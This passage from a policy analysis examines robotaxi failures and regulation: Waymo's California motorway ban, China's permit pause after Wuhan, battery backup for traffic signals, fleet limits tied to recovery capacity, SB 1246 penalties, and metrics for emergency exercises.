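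Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University and a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants the federal government to regulate remote operations. She told Reuters (published in Cyprus Mail) that companies should have to keep backup remote operations for a "catastrophic failure".

Backup staff and cars that can leave the road without remote help address different failures. Backup staff would have helped in San Francisco, where the network worked but staff were slow to answer the cars' requests. They would not have helped in Wuhan if, as many suspect, Baidu's cars had lost their connection. In a large earthquake, the network might fail in some districts while many requests arrive from others, so a company would need both.

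A regulation on backup staff would have to set how many people must be available and how soon. If staff need an hour to log in, most of the queue will have formed before they start. Companies could share a standby centre to save money, but its staff would have to know each company's system, and one earthquake could make all the companies need the centre at once.

### The motorway ban of November 2026

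On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into the same closed construction zone on Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on a motorway in the city. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every motorway in California, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

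Three cars making the same mistake at the same closure suggests a shared fault, as in the April and May incidents that led to Waymo's recall. Waymo had installed its repair in every car by the end of June. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV noted that the November incidents happened after this repair. Either the repair didn't cover closures like this one or it didn't work reliably.

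In an American recall, the company designs the repair and begins installing it without the regulator's approval. Waymo's cars were back on motorways in July, and the next incidents that the DMV cited came in November, so months of ordinary driving were not enough to show that the repair worked. This time, Waymo has to convince the DMV before its cars return to California's motorways. It should provide evidence not just from more miles but from many different closures, tested on a track or with a safety driver.

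Waymo also suspended motorway rides in its other markets, which include Phoenix, Miami and Austin. This makes sense if all the cars have the same software. If three human drivers had driven into the closure, the police might have fined them, but nobody would have banned every other driver in the state. A regulator can remove a fleet's shared fault from the road with one order, but the order also stops cars that would have driven safely that day.

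Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* points out that the ban could change the routes, length and cost of trips. The ban also moves cars from motorways onto city streets, where more of them could block traffic in another blackout.

### China after Wuhan

China reportedly responded more broadly to the Wuhan stoppage than California did to the blackout. Bloomberg reported that the authorities had stopped issuing new permits for automated vehicles. The Hong Kong outlet 星岛头条 also reported this, but its article drew on Bloomberg and is not independent confirmation.

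A pause like this limits how many cars the next failure can stop, but does nothing about the cars already on the road. It also affects companies that had no part in the failure. Pony AI still planned in the autumn to add more than 700 robotaxis by the end of the year, so the pause evidently didn't end the industry's growth. The pause may have ended by then, or the company may have been able to add cars abroad or under existing permits.

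The national safety standard that takes effect in July 2027 should do more, since it addresses what a car does when its connection fails. Wuhan's promised findings would also help, because other companies can't check whether their cars have the same weakness without a published cause.

### Backup power for traffic signals

A city can also use backup batteries to keep some signals from going dark. Modern LED traffic lights need little electricity. If a junction uses 300 watts, a 1.2-kilowatt-hour battery, with about a seventy-fifth of the capacity of a Jaguar I-PACE's, can run it for four hours.

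Four hours of battery power might not have been enough in December 2025. A four-hour battery that took over at noon would have run out at 4 pm, an hour before requests to Waymo's remote staff surged. An eight-hour battery would have lasted until after Waymo suspended its service. Identical batteries that start together also run out at about the same time, so a city that relies on them needs portable generators or police officers ready by then.

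Backup power at even some traffic signals could shorten the queue for remote help. In the earlier invented example, each car drove for ten minutes between requests, agents took three minutes per answer, and 596 of the 829 cars were standing still. If backup power halved the number of dark signals on their routes, each car would drive for about 20 minutes between requests, and 362 would be standing still. If agents also needed only one minute per answer, the queue would disappear.

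Suppose a battery cabinet costs $8,000 to install. Equipping the 200 most important junctions would cost $1.6 million, plus inspections and new batteries every few years. The records that Wallace and colleagues collected in New York suggest giving priority to junctions with turning bays. Backup power would also help human drivers, who crash more at dark signals, so the case for it doesn't depend on robotaxis. A city could still fairly ask robotaxi companies to contribute on streets their cars use heavily.

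Batteries don't protect against a failed server or a bad update. They could also hide a weakness, because engineers have fewer chances to notice that cars handle dark signals badly when the cars rarely encounter them.

### Should a fleet have to earn its growth?

Cummings and Koopman told Reuters that companies should face extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size, to show that they can handle large-scale failures. Koopman argued that a regulator who has seen a company mishandle a blackout should demand proof that it can handle an earthquake. Under its April rules, the DMV can limit a fleet's size when public safety requires it, but the rules don't require companies to pass such a test before expanding.

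A limit on the number of automated cars could itself lead to injuries if it sends passengers back to ordinary taxis, because Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. A fixed maximum also doesn't account for whether the cars can clear the road by themselves, although 2,000 cars with that ability may be less of a problem than 500 without it.

A fleet limit based on how quickly the company can retrieve its cars avoids much of this. In the blackout, people had to retrieve or move about 64 of the 829 cars, including some that had parked out of the way. Suppose a city wants every such car gone within two hours and a crew needs half an hour per car. Each crew can clear four cars, so the company needs 16 crews. If its fleet were five times as large and the same share of cars needed retrieval, it would need 80. The company could justify the larger fleet by hiring the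 extra crews or by improving the cars so that fewer needed retrieval, whichever was cheaper.

The test should treat cars that depend on the same software or remote staff as one fleet, even if they are different brands. Otherwise two companies could each pass separately and then fail at the same time.

### Who pays to clear the road?

Local emergency staff may have to move stalled robotaxis because, as of August, California law did not require companies to send anyone to the scene (Conklin, 2026, *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*). Smith thinks emergency services in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are "effectively subsidizing" automated vehicles. At the March hearing, Waymo and San Francisco's officials agreed that the company relied too much on first responders to remove its cars.

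IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that a new law, SB 1246, allows local penalties of up to $10,000 when a driverless car obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, and requires companies to provide stronger support from 2028. Conklin, who lobbied for the bill on behalf of California's cities, describes statewide standards for remote operators and "local incident technicians".

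The 30-minute threshold could let a company avoid a charge because public employees moved its car quickly. At the burning substation in December, firefighters moved the Waymo car themselves. If they took less than half an hour, the company would have paid nothing under a rule based on time alone. A fixed charge for every car that public employees have to move would be fairer and simpler to prove.

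The maximum penalty is also small compared with the cost of preventing an obstruction. At $50 an hour per person, a two-person recovery crew on duty around the clock costs about $876,000 a year, or about as much as 88 maximum fines. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, Koopman similarly argues that a traffic fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, and that what matters is what happens as a result. The threat of losing access to motorways, or permission to add cars, is probably a stronger incentive than either kind of fine.

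### What an emergency exercise should measure

In a tabletop exercise, staff from the company and the city talk through an invented disaster. This can reveal that two agencies each expect the other to close a road, but it can't show how long a hotline takes to answer. To measure that, the city has to place real calls without telling the company when. The company can also test its remote staff by sending them many recorded requests at once while the real cars stay parked.

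The exercise should then combine failures, as Smith and Wansley suggest. Organisers might cut the connection to some cars, send half the remote staff home and make recovery crews drive through rush-hour traffic. They should record the worst result as well as the average, because one blocked ambulance can matter more than many short delays. The last column gives a starting point from the San Francisco blackout.

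| What to measure | When to start and stop the clock | San Francisco, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the problem | From the first warning sign to the decision to limit service | Nearly six hours |
| Remote assistance | From a car's request to a usable answer | Not published |
| Stops in traffic | From the moment a car stops in a lane until it leaves the lane | At least two minutes each; full times not published |
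| Driving without a network | From the loss of the link until the car is out of traffic | Not tested |
| Hotline | From the first ring until someone who can act answers | One call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold |
| Emergency zone | From the city's message until the last car has left | A dispatcher was still on hold after 21 minutes |
| Recovery | From the request for a crew until the road is clear | More than 27 minutes for the car that stopped an ambulance |
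| Work left to the city | All the time that public employees spend on the company's cars | Two hours and 36 minutes of calls, plus the time spent moving cars |
| Delay to others | Extra journey time for ambulances, fire engines and buses | 40 minutes for an ambulance, 41 for a Muni vehicle |
| Return to normal | From the end of the emergency until service resumes without new stoppages | Service resumed the next day in most areas |
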